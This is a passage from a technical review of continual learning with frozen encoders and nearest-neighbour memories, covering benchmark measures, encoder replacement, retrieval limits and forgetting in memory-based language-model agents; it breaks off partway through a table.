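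On CLOC, none of the six did better than random guessing. The class means and linear classifiers probably failed because photos of a region's beaches, churches and restaurant meals do not form a single cluster. The linear classifiers were also trained on each photo only once, so this result does not contradict the advantage of a fully trained linear probe on ImageNet.

In another experiment on CGLM, the researchers replaced the lookup with a fixed network that classified the photos. Accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points with each of three encoders, and they conclude that the lookup is the main source of ACM's performance. But the fixed network had learned only from the initial photos, so it could not learn landmarks that first appeared later. The drop therefore shows only how much a system gains by learning from the stream at all. The comparison with the other six classifiers is a better guide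 to the value of nearest neighbours.

ACM also involves some training. Before the stream began, Prabhu and colleagues trained a small projection network on an initial part of the data (the first 20% for CGLM). This network converts the 2,048 numbers from ResNet50 into 256, and ACM stores these shorter vectors. Without the projection, online accuracy with ResNet50 was over 30 points lower, a loss as large as that from removing the lookup. With XCiT-DINO, an encoder whose features have only 512 numbers, the difference was about 5 points.

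Prabhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shorter vectors, since distances can become less informative as vectors get longer. But the projection network also learned from labelled photos of the relevant kind, so part of the improvement may come from learning which differences matter. ACM learns from the stream without gradient updates, but only after a round of ordinary training. The projection does not explain ACM's lead over the six classifiers, which used the same shorter vectors. The researchers report that the projection made little difference to the fully trained networks.

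### Repeated labels and the case against online accuracy

People often upload several photos of one place in a row. If the last photo showed the Eiffel Tower, "Eiffel Tower" is a good guess for the next one, so a system can score well without processing the new photo.

*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with a "blind classifier" that ignores the pictures and repeats the most common recent label. On CGLM, where random guessing gets about 0.01%, copying the previous label gave an online accuracy of 50%. On CLOC, the most common of the last ten labels was right 17% of the time. The order of the photos matters, and the earlier order had randomly shuffled photos with identical timestamps. Prabhu and colleagues later re-sorted the data by upload date and reported in their published code notes that the correlation grew slightly.

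Hammoud and colleagues then built OverAdapt to exploit the repetition. It trains one linear layer on a frozen encoder, using only the latest photos. Its online accuracy was 82% on CGLM, over 30 points more than ACM, and 27% on CLOC. But it had learned little beyond following the latest labels, and its retention at the end of the stream was 5% on CGLM and 1% on CLOC. Its margin over ACM also implies that ACM scored only around 50% on CGLM, about the same as the blind classifier.

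The original comparison gave ACM a further advantage on such data. ACM inserted a record after every photo, so it always had the previous label. The trained networks made predictions for a whole batch of 64 or 128 photos before learning from any of them. If someone uploaded ten pictures of a cathedral, ACM could use the first label for the second picture, while the networks might have to wait until the series was over. The six classifiers with frozen features learned after every photo, which may be one reason why ACM's lead on CGLM was 10 points in the comparison with them and 35 in the comparison with the trained networks.

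Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy as a replacement. After learning from photo t, the system classifies photo t + 1 + S instead of photo t + 1. They choose the smallest gap S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which is 256 photos for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. These gaps are large enough to skip a burst of similar uploads but cover less than 0.1% of either stream, so the general mix of photos should hardly change. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) includes the measure in its survey of evaluation methods.

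Under the new measure, OverAdapt's accuracy on CGLM fell by about 70 points. ACM's results held up better, but not in every comparison:

| Competitors | Measure | CGLM | CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-trained, one update per batch | Online accuracy | ACM ahead by 35 points | ACM ahead by 5 points |
| Gradient-trained, one update per batch | Near-future accuracy | ACM first with 29%, next best 21% | Trained networks first with about 13% |
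| Gradient-trained, 10 updates (CGLM) or 5 (CLOC) | Near-future accuracy | Trained network first with 38% | Trained network first with 16% |
| Other classifiers on the same features | Online accuracy | ACM ahead by 10 points | ACM ahead by 20 points |
| Other classifiers on the same features | Near-future accuracy | ACM ahead by 5–10 points | ACM ahead by 5–10 points |

The advantage over other classifiers on the same features is smaller but remains. Hammoud and colleagues confirm it on CGLM against two of these classifiers, the class-mean method and a streaming form of linear discriminant analysis. The advantage over trained networks remains on CGLM when the compute budget is tight, but disappears on CLOC. ACM still had the best retention on CLOC under the tight budget, at 27%.

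CosineFC was the best method on both streams when more computation was available. It trains the whole network on randomly replayed photos and compares features with class weights by cosine distance. Training may therefore work better than ACM for someone who has enough computing power for ten updates per batch. The case for ACM is strongest when the stream is fast and computing power is limited.

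Once the repetition was gone, methods with good retention also tended to adapt well, contrary to the common assumption that improving one worsens the other. The result makes sense for these streams because an old landmark can reappear at any time, and a system that still recognises it does not need to relearn it.

Near-future accuracy also has problems. Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that it may not definitively measure adaptation, that the right gap may change during a stream, and that it removes correlations between labels but not between pictures. It also doesn't test the premise that new data takes effect immediately. On CGLM, a system that learned from each photo within a second could score about the same as one that needed 200 photos to catch up. If a birdwatcher uploads forty pictures of the same warbler and corrects the first suggestion, getting the other 39 right is useful, even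 if the system does it by exploiting repetition. Online accuracy includes that benefit, but in the score it can be mistaken for broader learning.

The new-class and new-species experiments do not depend on the order of a stream, so this criticism does not apply to them.

### Learning how to compare examples

ACM uses a fixed distance to compare a photo with its records. In Query-Only Attention, Bekal and colleagues train a network to make the comparison. The system keeps the most recent examples in a buffer, evicting the oldest when it is full, and draws a support set from the buffer for each prediction. For every example x_j in the support set, with label y_j, the network Q computes a score from the query x, the example and its label. The prediction is the sum of the labels weighted by these scores:

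ŷ = Σ Q_θ(x, x_j, y_j) · y_j

Gradient updates then adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the error. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the network received 108 numbers for each comparison: 49 for the pixels of the query picture, 49 for the pixels of the stored picture and 10 for the stored picture's label. It returned a single score.

The method uses every example in the support set, as attention does, but without separate keys and values. According to Bekal and colleagues, the computation for full attention grows roughly with the square of the number of examples, while the computation for their method grows linearly.

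They expect the method to stay plastic because a way of comparing pictures can remain useful from one task to the next. When the task changes, the new examples enter the buffer and change the predictions, even if θ hardly changes. An ordinary network, by contrast, has to store each new task in its weights.

Bekal and colleagues tested this on three problems adapted from Dohare and colleagues. The first had 7,500 tasks, each using images of digits with their pixels scrambled in a new way. The second had 9,000 tasks, each distinguishing two classes from a small version of ImageNet. The third was a regression problem that changed gradually. On the two image problems, Query-Only Attention outperformed ordinary training and continual backpropagation on both current and past tasks. Full attention reached similar accuracy, but it learned more slowly and used 50% more parameters. On the regression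 problem, both attention methods kept their errors low, while ordinary training gradually got worse.

The digit experiment is weaker evidence than its 7,500 tasks suggest. Scrambling a digit's pixels gives an ordinary network a completely different input, but it does not change the distance between two pictures scrambled in the same way, because that distance is a sum of squared differences between matching pixels and scrambling only reorders the terms. With the same number of stored examples from the current task, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier should therefore do equally well on the first task and the last. Bekal and colleagues did not test one, so their results can't show whether a learned comparison is better than a fixed distance.

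The two gradient-trained competitors in that experiment may also have learned from far fewer pictures than Query-Only Attention. According to the paper's appendix, all the methods took 150 steps per task, with batches of 400 pictures for Query-Only Attention and single pictures for these competitors. If that is correct, the competitors learned from 150 pictures per task, while Query-Only Attention used nearly 60,000. The small ImageNet experiment is a fairer test of ordinary training, because it and both attention methods used batches of ten there. Continual backpropagation still learned from single pictures, and it trained on each picture only once, unlike in the experiments for which Dohare and colleagues designed it.

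Because Query-Only Attention keeps training θ, its plasticity could in principle decline. Bekal and colleagues looked for signs of this in the curvature of the loss surface. They took the curvatures λ_i in different directions, converted them into shares p_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j, and computed the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank is 10 if ten directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, and close to 1 if nearly all the curvature is in one direction. In ordinary training, it fell steadily from task to task as performance on new tasks declined, but it hardly fell in Query-Only Attention. This fits the account by Prakash and colleagues, in which a flat loss surface leaves little slope for learning. However, Bekal and colleagues measured the effective rank only for the final layer, and only on the digits and regression problems.

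The forgetting test gives the system more help than it might get in practice. To test an old task, Bekal and colleagues supplied the support set from a separate collection of past examples, which required knowing which task the test pictures came from. Good results therefore show only that the network can still use old examples when someone provides the right ones. The system itself may no longer hold them. In the digit experiment, the main buffer held at most 1,000 pictures and new ones arrived 400 at a time, so three batches of a new task were enough to evict everything from the previous one. To use the method on old tasks in practice, an engineer would need to store examples from all of them and find a way to select the right set for each query. Bekal and colleagues list this dependence on the support set as a key limitation.

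## What a fixed encoder cannot learn

### Distinctions missing from the features

The chiffchaff and the willow warbler are small European birds that look almost identical, and leg colour is one of the few visible differences. Suppose an encoder ignores leg colour and gives photos of the two species the same feature vectors. The nearest neighbours of any new photo are then a mixture of both species. If the species are equally common, the system identifies the right one half the time, however many records it has. A linear probe or a larger network on top of the encoder would do no better, because any rule gives the same answer for the same vector.

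A difference can also be present in the features but faint. Suppose each photo becomes 320 numbers, each with a variance of 1 within a species, and only the number for leg colour differs between the two species, by 4 on average. The squared distance between two photos then averages 640 within a species and 656 across species, but it varies by about 50 from pair to pair. With a hundred records of each species, the nearest record has the right label about three times in four. A linear probe that has learned to use only the leg-colour number is right about 98% of the time. Storing more records and voting among more neighbours can narrow this gap, because the information is in the features.

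Learning a new label is therefore much easier than learning a new distinction. When Geirhos and colleagues added 64 classes to their ImageNet memory, the new photos lay unusually far from the existing records, so the classes were new to the memory. But the encoder already produced different features for each class, so the memory needed only labelled examples. If the encoder had produced the same features for two classes, someone would have had to change it to separate them. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that a continual learner should ideally update its features over time, but leave that to future work.

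Encoders miss distinctions partly because training favours features that separate the training classes. Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025), in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?*, give the example of a network that learns to separate white horses from white unicorns. Only the horn distinguishes the two, so the network does not need to represent legs or manes. When they trained a network to tell airplanes from birds, and again to tell airplanes from frogs, different parts of the same airplane pictures influenced the answer.

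### Familiar photos and random noise

Bayle and colleagues ran two experiments on the strengths and limits of a frozen encoder, using a ResNet-18 image network trained on ImageNet. In the first, they applied the nearest class mean method to the encoder's features and compared the results with published figures for DSDM, a more elaborate memory that uses the same encoder and grows as data arrive.

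| Dataset | Nearest class mean | DSDM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 63.3% |
| CoRE50 (household objects) | 65.7% | 57.6% |

Bayle and colleagues call this close to the state of the art, which is generous for CIFAR-100, where class means trail by ten points. Still, class means use almost no continual-learning technique, and they are the same whatever order the classes arrive in. Their performance therefore comes mostly from the encoder, which had already learned from similar photographs of everyday things.

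The second experiment used 50,000 images of pure noise. The researchers labelled each image by whether its dot product with the same random pattern was positive or negative. A network trained on the raw pixels of 40,000 images classified the other 10,000 with 81% accuracy. A classifier trained on the ResNet-18 features stayed close to 50%, even on its own training images.

ResNet-18 reduces each image from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, but this reduction alone does not explain the failure. With enough training data, 512 random mixtures of the pixels would allow about 63% accuracy. The encoder's features gave lower accuracy, presumably because learning to recognise photographs favours features that are insensitive to noise.

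Removing the encoder would not make a nearest-neighbour memory work on this task, however. In 3,072 dimensions, even the closest of 40,000 noise images is almost unrelated to the query, so copying its label would be right only about 52% of the time. The task needs both the raw pixels and a trained classifier. Noise is also an extreme case. X-rays and radar images fall somewhere between holiday photos and noise, and the experiment does not show where in that range ImageNet features stop being useful.

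The two results cast doubt on benchmarks that split a familiar photo collection into tasks. A high score on CIFAR-100 may show only that the encoder was pretrained on similar pictures. Researchers can check this by reporting the accuracy of a class-mean classifier on the same encoder. DSDM scores about ten points above this baseline on CIFAR-100 but eight below it on CoRE50. Testing whether a system can keep learning also requires data unlike the pretraining data. Bayle and colleagues know of no continual-learning study in which the data changed drastically between tasks.

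The Online Patch Redundancy Eliminator (OPRE) stores compressed pictures instead of features. It cuts each picture into small patches, rounds the pixel values to six levels, and discards any patch that nearly matches a stored one. A new network then trains on the reconstructed pictures. That network reached 89.7% on CIFAR-10, 64.0% on CIFAR-100 and 79% on the noise images, without a pretrained encoder. OPRE preserves distinctions that a frozen encoder would discard, but the system has to train a network before it can use them.

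### What more records repair

Geirhos and colleagues tested how far a larger memory can compensate when test pictures differ from the stored ones. They kept the DINOv2 encoder fixed and compared a memory of ImageNet photos with one of around a billion pictures, most of them from Google's JFT collection. ViT-22B, a very large classifier, labelled the JFT pictures.

| Test set | Linear probe | ImageNet memory | JFT memory |
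|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photos that fool classifiers) | 71.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys and so on) | 74.4% | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.3% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photos) | 78.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |

The larger memory helped most with artwork and drawings. On ImageNet-Sketch, the memory's lead over the probe grew from 2.2 points to 8.7. A likely reason is that ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, while a collection as large as JFT probably contains many drawings, so a sketch of a goldfish can be matched with other sketches of goldfish. Some of the gain may not be due to the memory's size, since the labels also brought in knowledge from ViT-22B.

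On ImageNet-A, the larger memory closed only 2.3 points of a 12.5-point gap. The encoder does not explain the rest, because the linear probe uses the same frozen features. Letting Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among the neighbours from the ImageNet memory raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.4%, although Gemini's own training may have contributed to the gain.

Extra records can therefore cover cases missing from the memory, such as a drawing style or a bird's winter plumage. They compensate only slowly for a poor measure of similarity, and they cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has discarded.

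### Replacing the encoder

An engineer who needs the missing distinction has to train a new encoder or update the old one. This makes the existing records unusable, because the meaning of the numbers in a feature vector depends on the encoder that produced them. Suppose the old encoder puts redness first and leg colour second, and the new one reverses them. A robin that was (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.9), and a search of the old records returns the wrong birds. Separately trained encoders usually differ in far more complicated ways.

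The direct way to update the memory for a new encoder is to run every original photo through that encoder and replace every record. This requires the originals, which a memory of features and labels does not contain. Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026) estimate in *VIBRA* that processing billions of items takes hundreds of GPU hours. The old memory usually stays in service until the new one is ready, so the system temporarily needs storage for both.

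Backward-compatible training tries to make the old records usable with the new encoder by adding a loss term that penalises new features for being incompatible with the old ones. In the original version, the new features also have to work with the old model's classifier. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) describes the aim as searching the old records with new queries at least as well as before. Engineers can then replace records gradually. But the constraint can make the new encoder worse at telling classes apart, as *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes. If the old encoder gave chiffchaffs and willow warblers the same vectors, keeping the new vectors close to the old ones makes the two species harder to separate.

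Another approach leaves the new encoder unchanged and translates its queries into the old feature space. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) learned such a translation from a small sample of items encoded by both models. Its recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds, was 95–99% of what full re-encoding achieved.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that an adapter should be compared with the old encoder. In one of their text-search tests, upgrading raised recall from 0.8335 to 0.8805, so the old encoder already had 94.7% of the new one's recall. An adapter that scored less than that would be worse than no upgrade, and the best of five kinds reached 64% of the new encoder's recall. Across 15 pairs of encoders, an adapter beat the old encoder on only one, by a negligible margin.

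Yang and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because a perfect translation reproduces the old encoder's query, along with the encoder's mistakes. VIBRA instead trains the new query encoder towards the items that should match, guided by the combined outputs of three encoders. In searches between pictures and captions, its top result was correct 6.5 percentage points more often on average than the old model's, with the stored vectors unchanged. But even an ideal query encoder can only use the information in those vectors, so two records with identical vectors get identical scores for every query.

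### Correcting drift

The opposite approach moves the old records into the new feature space. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, describe the usual procedure for systems that keep only class means. When a new task arrives, the system encodes its photos with both the old and the new encoder and fits a map A that minimises the average of

‖A(f_old(x)) − f_new(x)‖²

It then applies A to the old means. The paper's own method, BiCyc, learns a second map in the reverse direction while the encoder trains, and penalises the pair if applying one after the other doesn't return a feature to its starting point.

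The table below gives results on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with encoders trained from scratch. SDC is an early drift-correction method from 2020, and BiCyc builds on AdaGauss, a method from 2024. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| SDC | 40.6% | 34.8 points |
| AdaGauss | 46.8% | 16.7 points |
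| BiCyc | 50.6% | 13.5 points |

This is substantial progress, but the frozen ResNet-18 in Bayle and colleagues' first experiment scored 53.5% on the same 100 classes with plain class means. The comparison is unequal because that encoder had already learned from more than a million ImageNet photos, but it suggests why freezing is so attractive when the new data resemble the pretraining data. Drift correction also matters less with a pretrained encoder. Xu and Krawczyk started from ImageNet weights on CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, and found much smaller differences between methods. They point out that people usually update such encoders slowly, so the features drift little.

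The map is estimated from new photos, so if the new task contains only ducks, it may poorly predict how the features of warblers have moved. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) addresses this with a set of unlabelled images that both encoders process. It estimates the movement of each old class as a weighted average of the movements of the most similar images, much like softmax voting. *PoTAS* (2026) points out that mapping a full memory also takes time, because the system has to convert every old record before the new encoder can serve queries. The map also cannot separate two records whose old vectors were identical.

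Re-encoding from the originals avoids the guesswork, but the new entries in the memory can be worse because of what the encoder has forgotten. In *Query Drift Compensation*, Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text encoder on five document collections in turn and then tested searches of all five. They scored the ranking of the top ten results out of 100.

| Treatment after the last collection | Average score |
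|---|---|
| Leave the old document vectors alone | 49.4 |
| Re-encode all documents with the latest encoder | 50.1 |
| Keep the old vectors and subtract average drift from queries | 53.5 |

Re-encoding made the queries and documents comparable again, but the latest encoder had become worse at representing the earlier collections. Re-encoding the first collection lowered its score from 34.8 to 33.8. Subtracting the drift instead kept the document vectors from the encoder that had represented them best. This requires knowing which collection a query concerns, because each collection needs a different correction. When Goswami and colleagues also trained each new encoder to stay close to its predecessor, the average score rose to 54.1, the same as training on all five collections together.

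If the old memory must eventually go, though, the new encoder still has to process every original. The most that reuse can do is postpone the work. Zhao and colleagues tested a method in which the old index nominates candidates for each query, and the new encoder processes only those candidates and re-ranks them. In the upgrade described above, this came within 0.0023 of the new encoder's recall after re-encoding 26.4% of the documents. They also proved that, on average, m queries with K candidates each require re-encoding at most this share of N documents:

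1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With 50 candidates per query, the bound was 29%, but the measured shares were 25–27% because some documents are candidates for many queries.

### Which records a search can return together

Even an ideal encoder faces a limit on which sets of records a search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a memory of n records in which each record and each query is a single vector of d numbers, scaled to length 1. A user might want any set of k records, such as the two photos that show a robin in snow. A set counts as retrievable if some query gives every record in it a dot product at least 2γ higher than that of any record outside it. If every possible set of k records is retrievable, then

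d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k records.

The proof is a packing argument. Queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because closer queries could not reverse the order of the records by the required margin. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Each set needs its own query, so representing more sets than this requires more dimensions.

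With a margin of γ = 0.1, retrieving every pair from a million records takes at least 12 dimensions, and retrieving every set of 100 takes at least 425. For sets of 100 from 100,000 records, the minimum is 329, slightly more than BirdNET's 320. But if any positive margin is enough and the numbers have unlimited precision, the required dimension depends only on the set size, k.

To test the best possible case for retrieving pairs, Weller and colleagues then removed the encoder and adjusted the query and record vectors directly, adding records until the optimisation failed. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that vectors with 1,024 dimensions could retrieve every pair from about 4 million records, and vectors with 4,096 dimensions every pair from about 250 million.

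The LIMIT dataset contains 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Its 1,000 queries ask who likes a particular thing, and each has two correct answers. These pairs of answers cover almost every possible pair among 46 people. Leading text encoders struggled to find even 20% of the answers in their top 100 results, while an ordinary keyword search was nearly perfect.

However, LIMIT is weak evidence for the dimension limit, because encoders with up to 4,096 dimensions failed on a version with only the 46 relevant people, which directly optimised vectors solved in 12 dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the best possible margin, up to a constant factor. So for a fixed k, the required dimension grows only logarithmically with the size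 of the memory.

The larger problem seems to be learning where to place the query. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, 2026) kept the stored document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best vector for each query. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, while trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, one large encoder answered its training queries perfectly but found only 7% of the answers to new ones.

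Nearest-neighbour classification is much less demanding than LIMIT because a classifier needs only enough neighbours with the right label, not every possible combination of records. A good encoder places many records with the same label together. The limit matters more when users can ask for arbitrary combinations. One solution is to store several vectors for each item. When Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on LIMIT, it found 99.8% of the answers to new queries.

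## Retention: how forgetting moves from the weights into the memory

### The claim and a counterexample

Prabhu and colleagues write that their nearest-neighbour memory "never forgets previously seen data". The argument is that predictions depend only on the records and a fixed distance. Adding a record changes neither the old records nor the distance, so it seems the old predictions must stay the same.

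But predictions also depend on the new records. Suppose each photo has a single feature, and the memory holds three records with label A, at 0.0, 0.2 and 0.4. A query at 0.2 with k = 3 retrieves all three, so the system predicts A. Someone then adds two records with label B, at 0.15 and 0.25. The three nearest records are now the A at 0.2 and the two Bs, so the system predicts B by two votes to one, even though every A record is intact and one matches the query exactly.

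Rank voting also switches to B, by 0.45 to 0.33. Softmax voting with a temperature of 0.07, taking similarity as 1 minus the distance, still gives A, but only by 50.5% to 49.5%. If the new records were at 0.16 and 0.24, softmax voting would switch to B too.

If B really is the more common label around 0.2, the change will help the system on new photos there, although it now gets the old one wrong. The change does harm if the B records are numerous for some other reason, such as one user having just uploaded forty pictures of the same bird.

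An advantage of the memory over weights is that its changes are local. With an exact search, a new record can change a prediction only if it becomes one of the query's k nearest neighbours, whereas a gradient update can change the prediction for any input. In *Integrating kNN with Foundation Models for Adaptable and Privacy-Aware Image Classification*, Doerrich, Archut and colleagues (2024) put chest X-rays and photos of skin lesions into one memory. Accuracy on the X-rays stayed at 89.9%, and accuracy on the skin photos fell from 69.8% to 69.0%, or about 12 more errors in 1,513 test images. X-rays and skin photos look so different that they are rarely among the nearest neighbours of the same query.

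Prabhu and colleagues also claim that their memory has no stability gap, which is the drop in accuracy on old data when a network starts training on new data, followed by a gradual recovery. A memory has no training phase that could cause one. However, a drop caused by new neighbours doesn't recover by itself. In the example, the query at 0.2 keeps getting the answer B until someone adds another A record close to it or removes a B record.

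### When an old answer is guaranteed

Prabhu and colleagues also give a narrower version of their claim, which they call consistency. If the system has received a photo and its label, it will give that label whenever the same photo comes back. The frozen encoder gives the repeated photo the same feature vector as before, so its distance from its own record is 0 and no other record can be closer. As long as the record is still in the memory, three conditions are then enough:

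- **k = 1.** A larger k is safe only if the voting rule gives an exact match more weight than all the other neighbours combined.
- **Exact search.** An approximate search may miss the matching record.
- **No conflicting duplicates.** Every record at distance 0 must have the same label. This fails if someone corrects a label and the system inserts the correction without deleting the mistake. It also fails if the encoder gives two species identical vectors.

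Their own system, ACM, guarantees none of these, because its k varies, its search is approximate and it inserts every photo it receives.

Consistency also applies only to exact repeats. Even with k = 1, a query at 0.24 in the example would change from A to B, because the new record at 0.25 is closer than the old one at 0.2. Prabhu and colleagues call consistency a sanity check and acknowledge that learning involves much more than memorising examples. Their retention tests used photos that were not in the memory. On CLOC, ACM's retention was only 27%, even though it had kept every record.

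### Six ways to lose stored knowledge

| What goes wrong | Example | Is the record still there? | Counterpart in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | The system deletes old sparrow records to make room | No | Catastrophic forgetting |
| Outvoting | The search finds a sparrow record, but warbler records outweigh it | Yes | New classes shift the boundaries in the output layer |
| Falling rank | Closer records push the sparrow record out of the top k | Yes | Partial: a network can keep knowledge that it no longer expresses |
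| Stale record | Taxonomists split a species, but the record keeps the old name | Yes | Outdated facts in the weights |
| Search miss | An approximate search passes over the sparrow record | Yes | None |
| Retrieval collision | Two tasks need different answers to nearly identical queries | Yes | Conflicting training examples with nearly identical inputs |

Eviction is the only one of these that destroys information. But an engineer can choose which records to delete, unlike in catastrophic forgetting, where gradient updates damage abilities without anyone selecting them.

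Functional forgetting means that a record is still in the memory but no longer determines the predictions it once did. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term for records whose rank has fallen, but it also applies to records that are outvoted or that the search misses. Suppose a sparrow record is the third closest to some query and the system consults ten neighbours. If the memory grows tenfold and the new records are spread like the old ones, more than twenty records will probably be closer, so the sparrow record drops out. This is harmless if most of the new records are also sparrows, but it causes mistakes if they are warblers.

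*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "spurious forgetting" in language models, where further training makes a model stop applying knowledge that it still has. Freezing the model's lower layers largely prevented this forgetting.

A network has no counterpart to search misses, because it does not search its weights. Many large memories use HNSW, a method that links each record to some of its neighbours and searches by following the links. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) explains that when new records replace deleted ones, repairing the links can leave other records with no incoming link. A search can then find those records only if it starts at them.

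Engineers can often undo functional forgetting by changing k, deleting the intrusive records or rebuilding the links. A network that has overwritten its knowledge of sparrows has to train on sparrows again, which is possible only if someone kept the photos. Staleness and collision are harder to repair, because the system must work out which of several intact records applies.

### Language-model agents on changing tasks

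The best evidence for collision comes from experiments on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running a database query. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for an agent to learn from experience while its weights stay frozen. All three used Gemini 3.6 Flash.

- **ReasoningBank** writes a short lesson after each task and stores it. For a new task, it retrieves the single most similar lesson and adds it to the model's context. This makes it a nearest-neighbour memory with k = 1 that stores advice instead of labels.
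- **GEPA** keeps rewriting one set of instructions, which the model receives with every task.
- **Meta-Harness** can edit the instructions, notes, skill files and controlling program. It keeps an edit only if accuracy on the current kind of task improves.

The agents worked through four streams, in which the 50 training tasks of each kind came in one block. They received no signal when the kind of task changed.

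- **Topic drift:** questions about three databases in turn, on different subjects.
- **Workflow drift:** requests with missing details, where the agent should ask the user for them, followed by complete requests, where needless questions count against it. The available functions were the same throughout.
- **Domain drift:** simulated science experiments, then complete user requests, then database questions.
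- **Compound drift:** two databases, then requests with missing details, then complete requests.

Let A[t, k] be the accuracy on held-out tasks of kind k after t training tasks, and B_k the accuracy before any learning. Training on kind k ends at τ_k, and the whole stream ends at T. With K kinds of task, Chen and colleagues define

P = (1/K) Σ (A[τ_k, k] − B_k)

S = −(1/K) Σ (I_k + F_k)

P is plasticity, the average gain by the end of each kind's own block. S is stability, which is 0 at best. F_k is forgetting, the drop from A[τ_k, k] to A[T, k], or 0 if accuracy did not drop. I_k is interference, the average amount by which accuracy fell below B_k before training on kind k began.

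On workflow drift, for example, ReasoningBank's accuracy on requests with missing details was 12.5 points above its starting level after the block of those requests, but only 4.5 points above it at the end, so F is 8.0. On complete requests, its accuracy was 1.5 points below its starting level before their block and 4.5 points above it afterwards. This gives P = (12.5 + 4.5)/2 = 8.5 and S = −(8.0 + 1.5)/2, or about −4.8.

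The averages over all four streams, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these methods trade stability for plasticity. ReasoningBank lost less than GEPA, but it had also learned about half as much, and GEPA still finished ahead. Part of each stability loss may be noise, because the formula counts random drops in accuracy but not random rises.

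On domain drift, where the domains were far apart, ReasoningBank worked as its design would suggest. Once the memory held lessons about a kind of task, the agent never retrieved lessons from another domain for such tasks, and there was no forgetting.

The agent did worse on kinds of task that it had no lessons about yet. The search always returned the closest lesson, however distant, so each of these tasks received an irrelevant one. On compound drift, lessons about databases lowered accuracy on requests with missing details to as much as 3.2 points below the starting level. The agent was losing an ability that the model had from its original training, even though the memory had never contained a record about it.

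### The collision in detail

The two kinds of user request involve the same functions and nearly identical wording. Requests with missing details had an average similarity of 0.837 to the closest stored request of the same kind and 0.840 to the closest stored complete request. By the end of workflow drift, 52% of the test requests with missing details retrieved a lesson from the complete requests, and 46% of the complete test requests retrieved a lesson from those with missing details. The memory held 50 lessons of each kind, so picking a lesson at random would have done about as well.

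Accuracy on requests with missing details fell by 8.0 points, from about 66% to 58%. The agent retrieved the right lessons for 48% of these requests. If those lessons still raised accuracy by 12.5 points where they were retrieved, the overall gain would have been 6.0 points. The actual gain was 4.5 points, which suggests that a wrong lesson was slightly worse than none.

The size of the loss varied, however. On compound drift the collision rate was again 52%, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. ReasoningBank had gained just 5.0 points from those lessons, so it had less accuracy to lose.

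ReasoningBank also retrieved only one lesson, so a single wrong match determined all the advice the agent received. With several lessons, the model might see both workflows and choose the one that fits the request, or it might confuse them. The experiment does not show how a memory with a larger k would behave.

GEPA forgot even more on the same stream. After the first block, the agent asked for missing details in 29.8% of the relevant attempts. GEPA then rewrote its instructions to suit complete requests, and that rate fell to 11.2%, while accuracy dropped by 13.0 points. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes measuring retention as the share of the original gain that remains. By that measure, ReasoningBank kept 36% of its gain on these requests and GEPA kept 16%.

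Task order also affected ReasoningBank less than GEPA. When Chen and colleagues randomly mixed the four kinds of task in compound drift, ReasoningBank's net gain fell only from 2.8 points to 2.3, whereas GEPA's fell from 5.8 to 0.9. A store that only adds lessons ends up with much the same contents in any order, but rewriting a single text can discard anything the latest tasks did not need.

### Old records that block new ones

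Old records can also interfere with a new one, preventing the system from using it. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, studied this with 50 travel-planning scenarios in which an agent had to follow an updated preference instead of the one it replaced. A traveller might have switched from budget hotels to four-star ones.

The researchers kept the question, the updated record and the correct answer the same, and added as many as eight other memories. Some of these were unrelated, some repeated earlier history, and some gave a conflicting value for the same preference. The agent received the top three results from either a keyword search or a search of feature vectors. The table shows the results with eight added memories.

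| Search | Added memories | Updated record in top three | Correct when retrieved | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Unrelated | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Keyword | Repeated history | 66% | 76% | 50% |
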